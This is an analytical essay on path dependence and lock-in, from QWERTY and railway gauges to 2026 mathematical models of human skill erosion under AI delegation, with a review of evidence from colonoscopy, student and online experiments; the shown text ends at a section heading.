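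A temporary price cut can affect adoption for a very long time even if there is no fold at any price. Suppose an office's response function is f(z) = 0.1 + 0.5z at the normal price of AI and 0.4 + 0.5z at a reduced price. The only stable share is 20% at the normal price and 80% at the reduced price. The office has written 1,000 reports at the normal price and is at 20% when the vendor cuts the price for the next 1,000. AI's share of all reports written so far rises to 38%. When the normal price returns, AI's share of new reports is 29%, and the excess over 20% halves only when the office has written 8,000 reports in all.

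Economists often call such effects "hysteresis". Cantner and Vannuccini (2016), in *Innovation and Lock-in*, cite a definition of it as the permanent effects of a temporary stimulus. An urn with two stable shares can show hysteresis in this sense even if its driver never crosses a fold, because the stimulus may determine which share the urn approaches. To identify a fold, the analyst needs to know the driver's value at each jump. Holding the driver constant and waiting, or repeating the cycle more slowly, also helps, because a lag shrinks in both cases but the gap between two folds remains.

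A market that turns back from a single winner may still have been locked in under the earlier conditions. Cantner and Vannuccini use a model of competing alternatives to show that improvements in the losing ones can reverse a market's convergence on one winner.

### QWERTY and railway gauge

Clean reversals are rare in the historical record. QWERTY comes close, because the keyboard outlasted the typebars that jammed. David cited experiments that showed a large advantage for the rival Dvorak keyboard. Puffert reports that Liebowitz and Margolis showed that those experiments were dubious and that retraining typists would probably never have paid for itself. The ergonomics expert Donald Norman puts QWERTY's disadvantage at about 10%, which is higher than the figures Liebowitz and Margolis preferred, but their argument about retraining costs still seems to hold.

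Their case against David's account of how typing teachers spread QWERTY is weaker. They pointed out that typists on other keyboards also won speed contests, but David hadn't relied on a contest to explain QWERTY's victory. They also argued that makers of rival keyboards could have trained typists themselves, but didn't show that any did so when it mattered. As Puffert says, the question of path dependence therefore depends largely on how much of the teaching came from manufacturers and how much from independent schools.

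Even a full answer to that wouldn't distinguish an urn from a fold. If independent schools did most of the teaching, QWERTY may have had a lucky early lead that grew, or the spread of touch typing may have been a driver that made a market with several keyboards unsustainable. To tell which, an analyst would have to see what would happen if touch typing spread more slowly or if the first schools preferred another keyboard, but neither happened in the only such market there was.

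Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, gives us more histories to compare. The engineer George Stephenson took the common gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches from a coal tramway near Newcastle to the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which became a model for others. A rival team had proposed 5 feet 6 inches for the same line. New railways nearly always matched the lines they connected to, so early choices spread through whole regions. By the 1870s North America had six gauges in wide use, and Australia and Argentina still have three each.

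These regions did not start under equal conditions, although they look like parallel histories that ended with different gauges. From the late 1830s many engineers favoured broad gauges, which left room for more powerful locomotives. By the 1860s narrow gauges had become attractive because they allowed sharper curves through rough country. Part of the variety therefore reflects when each region began to build. Chance still mattered, since engineers disagreed at every date and the choice often depended on who was in charge.

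The broad gauges also provide something like a reversed driver. Better locomotive designs soon removed much of the broad gauges' advantage, but regions that had adopted them did not simply go back, because the track and the rolling stock had to match. Spain still has a broad gauge, and Puffert reports an estimate that converting it would cost 5 billion dollars. In North America, railways agreed on a common standard fairly quickly once traffic between regions grew. This is good evidence of lock-in that coordination can end, but it doesn't identify a fold. That would require a condition that rose and fell within one region and a record of when the region's railways switched each way.

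In the table below, the urn has complete memory and the fold model has a short memory window.

| Test | Urn | Fold model | Result that would mislead | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest before the change | The share moves from the start and steadies with age | The share rests near a stable value, then jumps | An old urn that looks at rest, or a large shock that ends a real rest | Stock and flow shares from well before the change |
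| Parallel histories | Equal starts can end differently, and late changes of side become rare | Different basins give different ends, and noise can cause later changes of side | Histories that stop before they converge | Many copies with equal starts and long records |
| Response function | The next choice depends on the whole record | The next choice depends on recent choices and the driver | An S-shaped adoption curve, or a driver that changed along with the share | Choices made at many different shares under the same conditions |
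| Timing of shocks | A fixed number of choices matters less as the record grows | The same shock matters more near the fold, at any age | Shocks that grow with the market, or a response function that drifts | Similar shocks at several dates |
| Reversing the driver | The share lags and may take very long to return, or may stay if there are two stable shares | The share jumps back at a different value of the driver | A slow lag that looks like hysteresis | A driver that rises and falls, with long pauses |

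## Which structure the models of AI delegation have

In 2026 several researchers published mathematical models of AI delegation. Most have two variables: x, the fraction of people or tasks that rely on AI, and s, people's skill at the same work without AI, from 0 to 1. Relying on AI lowers skill, and lower skill makes AI more attractive. This feedback can produce two stable states, one with little reliance and high skill and one with heavy reliance and low skill. The models differ in how the low-reliance state ends, which determines whether recovery from small disturbances slows beforehand.

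### Skill as a short memory

In the model by Frigerio and colleagues, practice raises a person's skill towards 1 and reliance on AI lets it decay towards 0, both at the rate ε. Average skill then follows

ds/dt = ε(1 − x − s).

The solution is a weighted average of all past levels of unaided work, 1 − x, in which older levels count exponentially less. The same rule, which Lambiotte also uses, describes gradual forgetting in an urn with a memory window of 1/ε. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, the default rate in that model gives a window of five weeks.

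So these models belong with the short-memory processes, which behave like a fold model with noise. Chance has little effect on these models in a large population. When Lambiotte increased the number of simulated people from 5,000 to 50,000, the boundary between the two outcomes hardly moved but became four to five times sharper.

The outcome for such a population depends on who has the skill as well as on the average. Lambiotte started several populations with 70% of people using AI and an average skill of 0.6. Everyone went back to unaided work when a large fraction of the non-users were skilled, but everyone ended up using AI when few non-users were skilled and AI users held most of the skill. A unit of skill counted about three times as much in a non-user as in an AI user, whose skill keeps eroding until they return to unaided work.

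In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026), skill loss leads to two stable states only when people also adjust their reliance on AI to how well they do without it. If they delegate a fixed fraction x of tasks, their skill settles at (1 − x)/(1 − x + Δx) from any starting point, where Δ is the strength of skill decay. With Δ = 2 and 30% of tasks delegated, that is 0.54.

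### Absorbing states that lose their stability

Lambiotte's simplest version has people who change method only by copying colleagues, and who more often copy those whose work is worth more. An expert's unaided work is worth 1 and AI-assisted work is worth b. With time in weeks, the share of AI users follows

dx/dt = 0.8·x(1 − x)(b − s_H),

where s_H is the average skill of the people who currently work without AI. The factor x(1 − x) reflects how often users and non-users meet. It is zero when nobody uses AI and when everybody does, so both of these are absorbing states.

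An absorbing state can still be unstable, meaning that the other method would spread if a few people used it. In a population of experts, s_H is 1, so AI use by a few people dies out if b is below 1 and spreads if b is above 1. Skill erosion doesn't affect this threshold because nobody has lost any skill yet.

The threshold for going back is lower. Suppose everyone uses AI and has no unaided skill left, and one person, whom Lambiotte calls a holdout, stops using it. The holdout's work is poor at first and improves with practice, but the holdout may give up at any time. Lambiotte shows that holdouts multiply only if their skill, averaged over the time they hold out, exceeds b. If holdouts gave up at random after two weeks on average, and their skill recovered at a rate of 0.2 a week, that average would be 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or about 0.29. The least skilled holdouts give up soonest, which raises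 the threshold to 0.32.

When b is between 0.32 and 1, both absorbing states are stable. Doubling the speed of relearning raises the threshold of return from 0.32 to 0.49, which makes going back easier. The speed of erosion changes the unstable share between the two states but doesn't change either threshold. At b = 0.6, that share is 71% when skills erode at 0.1 a week and 48% when they erode at 0.4. Retraining people who want to work unaided would therefore do more to make a return possible than slowing the loss of skill, although slower loss would make the population harder to tip in the first place.

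Recovery does slow as b approaches 1. Near x = 0, the number of AI users falls at a rate of

0.8(1 − b) per week.

A small group of users takes about 3 weeks to fade at b = 0.6, 12 weeks at b = 0.9 and over two years at b = 0.99. The rate of fading falls linearly as b rises, unlike the square-root fall before a fold, so an observer who measured it at b = 0.6 and b = 0.8 could extrapolate to the correct threshold.

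But seeing it would require an experiment. With no AI users, there are no fluctuations whose variance or autocorrelation could be measured. An experimenter would have to introduce a few users and time how long they take to disappear. The share that could be introduced safely shrinks as b approaches 1, because the unstable share, once skills have adjusted, is about 15% at b = 0.9 but only 1.5% at b = 0.99. After b passes 1, a population with no AI users stays that way, but introducing a single user can lead to everyone using AI.

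Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, have a similar structure with AI's capability, K, as the driver. A value of 1 means that AI matches a fully skilled person. Their equations are

ds/dt = α(s + e)(1 − s)(1 − x) − β·s·x
dx/dt = γ(K − s)·x(1 − x) + δ·x²(1 − x).

People learn at a rate α from the tasks they still do themselves and forget at a rate β when they delegate. They delegate more when AI is better than they are, and the δ term adds pressure from others who delegate. The constant e, set at 0.01, allows some relearning from zero.

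Near the state of full skill and no delegation, a small amount of delegation fades at the rate γ(1 − K), which again falls linearly to zero as K rises to 1. At K = 1 the unstable equilibrium meets this low-reliance state and makes it unstable, in what is called a transcritical bifurcation. Unlike at a fold, the low-reliance state still exists afterwards. Complete dependence is stable at every K, so making AI less capable would never by itself return people to low reliance.

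In simulations with 100 people, skill collapsed before K reached 1. Average skill stayed above 0.80 for K below 0.80, then fell to 0.59 at K = 0.85 and to 0.16 at K = 0.90. The fall was steepest near K = 0.85, and changing the other parameters moved this point between about 0.82 and 0.92. Park and colleagues attribute the early collapse to random fluctuations that push people across the unstable boundary.

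If that is right, the value of 0.85 depends partly on how long the simulations run. Longer simulations would allow more time for a chance collapse, so the collapse should come at a lower K. Park and colleagues suggest watching for critical slowing down as AI approaches the threshold. Their equations predict this slowing, but at K = 0.85 the recovery rate is still 0.15γ, so anyone who waited for a rate close to zero would be too late. They describe the threshold as a hypothesis derived from the model.

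They also overstate how hard it is to leave the dependent state. They put the recovery time at around 1/(αe), which is 100/α, and write that even removing AI completely can't restore the lost skill. But if x is zero, the first equation takes skill from 0 to one half in about 4.6/α. Relearning starts very slowly but speeds up as skill returns. Their sensitivity test is consistent with this, since making e 25 times as large shortened recovery only 2.8-fold. In this model, people stay dependent mainly because they keep delegating, though recovery could still take a very long time if α is small.

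A third case is a model in *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (Krakauer, 2026), in which a population chooses between learning a skill and leaving the work to a tool. The tool fails more often when fewer people use it. Universal skill and universal outsourcing are both absorbing states, and the cost of learning can serve as the driver. With Krakauer's parameters, the skilled state has a recovery rate of 1.8 at a learning cost of 10, and the rate falls linearly to zero at a cost of about 11.8.

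### Folds

People sometimes try a method that nobody around them uses. Even a little of this turns the absorbing states into ordinary stable equilibria, each of which ends at a fold. Frigerio and colleagues include it as spontaneous switching at a rate m:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(b − c·x − s) + m(1 − 2x).

The term c·x represents crowding. As more people use AI, their work becomes more alike and therefore less valuable. In a population at rest, s equals 1 − x, so AI's advantage in the first bracket becomes b − 1 + Γx, where Γ = 1 − c. Γ is the net feedback, with skill erosion adding 1 and crowding subtracting c.

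To find the folds, set dx/dt to zero and solve for b:

b = 1 − Γx − m(1/x − 1/(1 − x)).

The folds are where this curve turns, which requires

Γ = m(1/x² + 1/(1 − x)²).

The expression in brackets is smallest at x = 1/2, where it equals 8. So folds exist only if Γ is greater than 8m, which is the condition Frigerio and colleagues give for bistability. In their main example, c is 0.25 and m is 0.002, so Γ is 0.75 and 8m is only 0.016.

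These values give the folds reported earlier, at b = 0.925 and b = 0.325. At the upper fold only about 5% of people use AI, so a manager watching adoption figures would have seen almost no change before use rose to over 99%.

The same equation shows how the straight-line slowing of an absorbing state turns into the square-root slowing of a fold. When few people use AI and skills adjust quickly, the recovery rate is approximately

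√((1 − b)² − 4mΓ).

Without spontaneous switching, the recovery rate is 1 − b, which falls linearly to zero at b = 1. With switching, the rate reaches zero at a smaller b and falls steeply just before that point. Switching also keeps a few AI users in the population at all times, so there are fluctuations to observe. If skills adjust more slowly, recovery takes longer throughout, but the rate still reaches zero at the same value of b.

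These results assume that everyone has the average skill. But the people who currently work without AI are the ones who have been practising, so their work is better than the average suggests. Frigerio and colleagues measure this effect with a ratio ρ, the speed at which skills change divided by the speed at which people change method. When each person has their own skill level, the contribution of skill erosion falls from 1 to 1/(1 + ρ). With ρ = 1 and the same crowding, Γ falls from 0.75 to 0.25 and the folds move to 0.79 and 0.96. Above a ρ of about 2.8, the folds disappear. Simulations of 4,000 people agreed well with this.

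When ρ is high, however, people stay with one method for a long time, and the population splits into highly skilled people and people who depend on AI. Average skill can hide this split, so a policy that makes it easier for a population to go back may still leave many individuals without the skill.

Lambiotte calls spontaneous trying "exploration" and measures it as the fraction of decisions that people make at random. With 0.5% exploration the folds are at b = 0.40 and b = 0.91, and with 2% they are at 0.48 and 0.82. Exploration narrows the gap between the folds because there is always somebody to copy. The gap narrows further if AI also works better for skilled users. In a version with crowding, the gap shrank from 0.24 to 0.05 when AI-assisted work gained 0.4 for each unit of the user's own skill.

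Krakauer's main model has one user and one tool, and x is the fraction of steps that the user leaves to the tool. The driver is a, the tool's availability, which runs from 0 to 1. With the baseline parameters the equations are

ds/dt = (1 − x)(τ − s) − 1.2·x·s
dx/dt = 3a·σ(s)·(1 − x) − (1.1 − a)·x.

The function σ(s) is the temptation to use the tool. It is close to 0 for a skilled user and rises steeply towards 1 as skill falls below one half. The ceiling τ is the fraction of the tool's workings that a user can learn to reproduce, which Krakauer calls transparency. It is near 1 for a map and low for satellite navigation.

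With τ = 1, the folds are at availabilities of 0.38 and 0.87. Just before the upper fold, the user still has a skill of about 0.91 and delegates only about 8% of steps. Recovery slows as availability rises toward this fold. The slower of the two recovery rates is 0.39 at an availability of 0.6 and, calculated from the equations, about 0.08 at 0.85.

Krakauer also reports that an untrained user collapses into dependence at an availability of 0.38 and a well-trained one only at 0.87. These thresholds are the same two folds. The dependent state first appears at 0.38, and a user who has never learned the skill is already in its basin. The trained user starts in the skilled state's basin and stays there until that state disappears at 0.87. Slower recovery from disturbances could therefore warn the trained user of the collapse, but not the untrained user, who was never in the skilled state.

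The model no longer has two stable states if transparency (τ) is too low or the skill is too hard to acquire. When τ is below one half, even constant practice can't lift skill above the level at which temptation rises, so every user becomes dependent. In an extended version, making the skill hard enough to acquire causes the two folds to meet, and skill then declines gradually as the tool becomes more available. Krakauer also notes that chance can eventually move a user out of the skilled state before the fold.

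*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) tracks mental abilities and has no variable for the share of work delegated. In the model, reasoning and knowledge support each other, and AI weakens reasoning's contribution to knowledge. When this weakening is strong enough, raising the AI's capacity leads to a fold at 11.98, beyond which no equilibrium with any knowledge remains. Recovery from small disturbances slows as the capacity approaches the fold, approximately following the square-root rule.

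### Two stable states at every level of AI skill

The full model by Huang and Vishnoi has no fold to approach. With q for the skill of the AI, it is

ds/dt = s(1 − s)[(1 − x)(1 − s) − Δ·x·s]
dx/dt = κ·x(1 − x)[(1 − s)² − (1 − q)²].

The squares measure the errors of the person and the AI. People delegate more when the AI's error is smaller, at a speed set by κ. Huang and Vishnoi prove that full skill without delegation and complete delegation without skill are both stable for every q between 0 and 1.

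The AI's quality, q, affects which of the two stable states a person ends up in. On a graph of delegation against skill, the boundary between the two basins is a rising curve, so more skilled people can delegate more without ending up dependent. As q rises, the whole curve moves down and the basin of dependence grows. That basin covers almost the whole graph as q approaches 1 and almost none of it as q approaches 0.

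In this model, a person who has full skill and never delegates stays that way as AI improves, as long as AI remains imperfect. But an improvement in AI can stop someone who is still learning from reaching full skill. A student with a skill of 0.4 who delegates 30% of tasks may be on the way there, and the improvement can move the boundary between the two outcomes past that student. No equilibrium has disappeared, and the student was not at one, so no recovery rate could have given a warning.

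For a person at full skill, slower recovery from a small amount of delegation would be hard to interpret. Such delegation fades at the rate κ(1 − q)², which with κ = 3 is 0.75 at q = 0.5 and 0.03 at q = 0.9. Recovery therefore slows greatly as AI improves, but no jump follows while AI remains imperfect. The slowing does indicate that the basin of attraction around full skill is shrinking.

Skill recovers slowly whatever the quality of the AI. Near full skill and without delegation, the deficit u = 1 − s approximately follows du/dt = −u², so smaller deficits take longer to halve. A deficit of 0.1 takes about 11 units of time, and a deficit of 0.01 takes about 100. An observer could mistake this for critical slowing down, a warning sign of a tipping point, even if AI never changed. The slow recovery comes from the factor s(1 − s), which Huang and Vishnoi chose to keep skill between 0 and 1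 and do not present as a finding about how people learn.

### When crowding leaves one equilibrium

Crowding works against lock-in because it makes AI less valuable as more people use it. In the model by Frigerio and colleagues, with their standard rate of spontaneous switching, the two folds meet when c reaches 0.984. With stronger crowding, each value of b has a single stable share. If c is 1.2 and nobody switches spontaneously, the net feedback is −0.2 and the share of AI users is 5(b − 1) for b between 1 and 1.2. The share rises from zero at b = 1 to 40% at b = 1.08, and it falls back along the same path if AI becomes less valuable.

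Lambiotte finds the same when each person has their own skill. Two absorbing states are both stable only if c plus the threshold of return without crowding is below 1. Otherwise, users and non-users can coexist, and their shares change continuously.

Slowing recovery would be a false alarm in this case. Without exploration, a few AI users in a population of experts fade at 0.8(1 − b) per week whether crowding is strong or weak, because they are too few to crowd anyone. The rate reaches zero at b = 1. Beyond that point, AI use spreads to everyone if crowding is weak, but grows only gradually with b if crowding is strong. An observer can't tell from the recovery rate which of the two to expect.

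More varied AI output weakens crowding, which is good for users but makes lock-in harder to undo. Frigerio and colleagues derive c from how often two pieces of work fall into the same category. With ρ = 1, cutting c from 0.25 to 0.10 moves the upper fold only from 0.96 to 0.95, but the lower fold from 0.79 to 0.65.

The table sorts the models by how the low-reliance state ends.

| Model | Driver | End of the low-reliance state | Slowing beforehand |
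|---|---|---|---|
| Frigerio and colleagues, weak crowding | Benefit of AI | Fold at 0.925, or at 0.96 if each person carries their own skill | Yes, with the square root |
| Lambiotte, 2% exploration | Benefit of AI | Fold at 0.82 | Yes, with the square root |
| Krakauer, one user | Availability of the tool | Fold at 0.87 | Yes, with the square root |
| Lambiotte, no exploration | Benefit of AI | Absorbing state loses stability at 1 | Yes, in a straight line, but with no fluctuations |
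| Park and colleagues | Capability of AI | Loses stability at 1, but noise ends it near 0.85 | Yes, though far from complete when noise acts |
| Krakauer, population | Cost of learning | Absorbing state loses stability at about 11.8 | Yes, in a straight line, but with no fluctuations |
| Huang and Vishnoi | Skill of AI | Remains stable while AI is imperfect | Reliance recovers more slowly, with no jump to follow |
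| Strong crowding, no exploration | Benefit of AI | Share rises gradually from zero | Yes, with no jump to follow |

### A temporary boost

A sudden, temporary change can also lock in a population. Lambiotte started with simulated populations with 2% exploration that had settled in the low-use state, where the benefit of AI, b, was 0.6. He then raised b to 1.2 temporarily, as a period of low prices might, and returned it to 0.6. None of 20 populations stayed at high use after a 15-week boost, 30% did after 16 weeks, and all did after 17 weeks.

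The boost has to last long enough for AI use to spread and skills to erode. With 0.5% exploration, the critical length rose to about 24 weeks because there were fewer AI users to copy at the start. The critical length also depended on how fast skills eroded. At 2% exploration, it was 37 weeks when skills eroded at a rate of 0.05 a week and 11 weeks at a rate of 0.8. Lambiotte counted a population as locked in if most people still used AI 400 weeks after the boost. With exploration, a finite population would eventually escape by chance.

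Slowing recovery from small disturbances would give no warning of this, because the population was at b = 0.6, well below the fold at 0.82, and recovered as quickly as ever until the boost began. The critical length of the boost also doesn't depend on how long the population had worked without AI, as long as everyone was fully skilled. In an urn with complete memory, a population that had worked without AI for longer would need a longer boost.

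### Choosing among AI systems, benchmarks and suppliers

All the models so far treat AI as a single option. An urn with complete memory appears instead in models of which system people choose, or which benchmark they use to compare systems.

Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025) simulate how evaluators choose benchmarks in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*. At each step, an evaluator publishes a new benchmark with probability γ and otherwise picks an existing one. The chance of picking a given benchmark is proportional to its number of past uses raised to the power 1.5, with a discount if recent use has been so heavy that developers may have tuned their models to it. Without the discount, a benchmark with 60 past uses would have about a 65% chance of being picked over a rival with 40.

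Past uses never lose weight in this model, so apart from the discount and the newcomers it is an urn with complete memory. Its power is above 1, which in an urn without a discount or newcomers means that one option takes every choice after some point. Consistent with this, one benchmark dominated in the simulations when almost no new ones appeared, whatever the size of the discount. There is no critical slowing down before one benchmark dominates, because no driver moves the market to a threshold.

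Cebrian and colleagues found that a very low rate of new benchmarks was enough to prevent dominance. They measured concentration as the sum of the squared shares, which is 1 if one benchmark receives every choice. Concentration fell below 0.2 once γ, the rate of new benchmarks per step, was about one in 10,000. That threshold is difficult to take literally, because each simulation ran for 10,000 steps and so added only about one new benchmark. A concentration below 0.2 requires at least six benchmarks, so most of those that shared the choices must have been there from the start.

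They also measured concentration in actual use. One institution held about 31% of the influence over benchmarks, measured by citations and GitHub stars, while the most productive developer made only 17% of the AI models in their data. An urn process could produce such concentration, but so could differences in quality, and data from a single point in time can't distinguish between them.

For suppliers of AI, the usual argument for lock-in is a data flywheel. A better model attracts more users, whose feedback then improves the model. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, write a supplier's stock of useful data, D, as

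dD/dt = ηQ − μD,

where Q is usage, η is the amount of data extracted from each unit of usage and μ is the rate at which data go out of date. Old usage counts less and less, so this too is a model with short memory. If the feedback is weak, an equal split between suppliers is stable and a lead fades. If it is strong, the lead grows until one supplier has the whole market.

A supplier's lead would take longer and longer to fade as the feedback approached the threshold where the equal split loses its stability. Zhang and Zhang find this threshold by studying very small leads, so their method can't show whether the suppliers' shares would jump once the feedback passed the threshold or move apart gradually, as they do in the symmetric urn.

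The paper argues that the ratio η/μ drives tipping, so a market should tip once suppliers extract data quickly enough relative to how fast the data age. Its formula doesn't support this. The formula contains the factor ηQ/(μD), and when the stock of data is steady, ηQ equals μD, so the factor is 1 whatever the extraction rate. Stability then depends on whether the force that closes gaps between suppliers outweighs the combined effect of how strongly customers respond to quality and how much data improve it. With the paper's own values for four suppliers, the combined effect is about 1.6 and the force that closes gaps is about 0.6. By this calculation, the equal split is already unstable in the baseline, where the paper describes it as stable.

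The flywheel may still operate, but a regulator could not rely on this formula to predict that limiting data extraction equally for all suppliers would make the market more even. This conclusion does not apply to sharing data between suppliers, because sharing would weaken the link between one supplier's usage and the quality of its own model.

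## What the evidence on AI use says about the models' assumptions

The fold models of AI delegation assume that unaided skill fades when people stop practising, that it does not come back too easily, and that the people who lose it are the ones who decide how much to use AI. Krakauer notes that no earlier study measured skill, reliance and the threshold for collapse together. The evidence therefore comes from separate studies of pilots, doctors, school students and online volunteers.

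### How fast unaided skill fades

The broadest evidence on forgetting predates AI assistants. In 1998 the psychologist Winfred Arthur (not the economist W. Brian Arthur) and co-authors pooled 189 results from 53 studies of people who had stopped using a skill. Krakauer reports that they found a loss close to zero right after training and about 1.4 standard deviations after a year without use. An average person who lost that much would rank below about 92% of the original group. Cognitive skills that depend on accuracy faded faster than physical skills that depend on speed. Krakauer fitted a curve to these results and got half-lives of about 48 days for cognitive skills and 106 days for physical ones.

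The fitted curve levels off, so 48 days is the time in which people lose half of what they will eventually lose, which may be much less than half of their skill. The meta-analysis reports losses in standard deviations, which don't convert into a fraction of an expert's skill, the quantity that the models track. It therefore supports a rate of fading of about 0.1 a week for cognitive skills, but not a level at which the fading stops.

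That floor can determine whether a fold exists. In the main example by Frigerio and colleagues, the floor is zero, so someone who relies on AI for long enough loses all unaided skill. Their general model has a floor η, which lowers the net feedback from 1 − c to 1 − η − c. With their crowding strength of 0.25 and their standard rate of spontaneous switching, the folds vanish once η exceeds about 0.73. At these settings, if AI users keep three quarters of their unaided skill, the model has no tipping point, however quickly they lose the other quarter.

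The models also assume that recent practice counts most, and research on pilots supports this. According to Krakauer, airline pilots' manual flying depends much more on how recently they have flown by hand than on their total experience or the time since their training.

The most direct evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting polyps in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of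 unaided colonoscopies before the introduction (226 of 795) and 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648). This is a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Part of that fall may not reflect a loss of skill. Poland suspended its screening programme at the start of 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists instead. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors were busier and may have seen different kinds of patient. Even with the AI on, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of colonoscopies, compared with 28.4% before the AI was introduced. AI usually raises detection, so a change in patients or workload probably explains some of the drop.

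Detection fell at all four centres, and the fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. But it was largest at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, and they acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean. The study is a reasonable early sign of skill loss, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how fast skill is lost.

At face value, the doctors kept 79% of their detection rate, above the floor of 73% at which the folds vanish. But this was after only three months, during which they still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI. Heavier or longer reliance on AI might reduce the share they keep.

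### Forgetting and never learning

Experiments with students mostly measure how much people learn with AI, not how much they forget. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested GPT-4 with nearly a thousand high-school students practising mathematics. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* describes the three groups, all in Turkey. One used an interface like ordinary ChatGPT, another used a tutor version that gave hints and drew on teachers' input, and a control group had only textbooks and notes.

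During practice, the first group did 48% better than the control group and the tutor group did 127% better. In an exam without AI, the first group did 17% worse than the control group, and the tutor group did about as well as the control group. So the design of the tool mattered a great deal. The first group had also learned little that they could forget, because they had used the AI to get through the exercises that should have taught them the material.

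*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. It compares problems that are more susceptible to AI help with those that are less so, and supervised work with unsupervised work. It concludes that generative AI reduced students' study time and the knowledge they gained. Nobody assigned the students to use AI, so this evidence is less secure than evidence from a randomised trial, but it reflects ordinary use over a long period.

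A student who never acquires the skill is like Krakauer's untrained user, who was never in the skilled state that disappears at a fold. Evidence that AI hinders learning therefore supports the worry about dependence, but doesn't show that skilled people are approaching a fold.

Adults who already have a skill can also do worse after using AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 online participants. In each, one group solved a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, then lost access to GPT-5 without warning. A control group worked without AI. Both groups then got the same three problems to solve without help, and could skip any of them without penalty.

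| Experiment | People analysed | Solved unaided, AI group and control | Skipped, AI group and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% and 74% | 20% and 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% and 77% | 10% and 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% and 89% | 8% and 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues dropped participants who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could reach three by copying the AI's answers. The second experiment fixed this with a pretest that everyone took unaided. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the gap in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

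In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group reported using the AI mainly for direct answers, and these participants later solved 65% of the test problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, close to the control group's 77%. People chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap, although the groups had done about equally well on the pretest.

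Less practice during the session and less willingness to try are better explanations than forgetting, since people don't forget how to subtract fractions in fifteen minutes. Effort may have slipped easily because pay didn't depend on correct answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take. Unaided work then feels harder, and AI becomes more attractive the next time. That would be positive feedback even without any loss of skill. But they tested people only immediately after taking the AI away, so they can't rule out that the effect wears off within hours.

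### Relearning, and what happens when AI goes away

The point at which people would go back to unaided work depends heavily on how fast they relearn. Suppose the holdouts in Lambiotte's model, who stop using AI while others still use it, give up at random after two weeks on average. If they could regain half their lost skill in five days, unaided work would spread again once the value of AI-assisted work fell below about 66% of an expert's unaided work. If regaining half took fourteen weeks, that value would have to fall below about 9%.

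Almost nothing is known about where real relearning falls in that range. Frigerio and colleagues use the same rate for gaining skill as for losing it, a simplification that isn't based on measurement. A psychological theory of disuse that Krakauer cites suggests that the two rates differ, because it distinguishes how well a memory is stored from how easily a person can retrieve it. A skill that someone can't perform today may still be stored, and practice could then restore it faster than the person first learned it. If this is true of most of AI users' skills, going back would be easier than the models imply.

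A Norwegian trial comes closest to testing the models' assumptions. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
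|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The trial was also large enough to make a lasting loss as large as the one in Poland unlikely. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell to 0.69 of their earlier value. In Norway, the lower confidence limits for the equivalent ratio were 0.76 for the experienced doctors and 0.79 for the others. The comparison is rough because the two studies counted different kinds of growth.

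Pedersen and colleagues suggest that skill loss may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If that is the explanation, the Norwegian doctors recovered within months. For the experienced group, the average colonoscopy in the last phase took place about four months after the average one in the AI phase. For the others, the gap was about six months.

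But it is equally possible that the Norwegian doctors lost nothing in the first place. AI didn't improve the experienced doctors' results, and some doctors found its sound signal disturbing, so they may not have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and on average, their last-phase colonoscopies took place about 17 months after their first-phase ones, so improvement with practice could have hidden a loss. Three of them also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The trial reports one detection rate for each phase, so a dip that faded over a few weeks wouldn't show.

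Other evidence from colonoscopy is just as mixed. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians. A commentary, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, treats longer records by Okumura and co-authors as reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues report that, in those records, detection without AI held up over three years in which AI was in use. They add that doctors may have improved with time, as could also have happened in their own trial.

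Researchers could also learn from natural experiments, such as outages or Italy's ban on ChatGPT, which lasted about four weeks in the spring of 2023. But the ban came only four months after ChatGPT's release, so few people can have lost much skill to it by then. Researchers could learn more about relearning from an interruption today, if somebody had measured people's unaided work beforehand.

Even a well-measured interruption in AI access would not show whether people are locked in. An interruption forces everyone to practise, so it can show how quickly skill returns, but lock-in concerns what people choose while AI is available. To test for lock-in, researchers would have to give AI back after people had relearned and see whether they returned to their old level of use, or make AI gradually less useful and record when people gave it up.

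### How often people reconsider, and who decides

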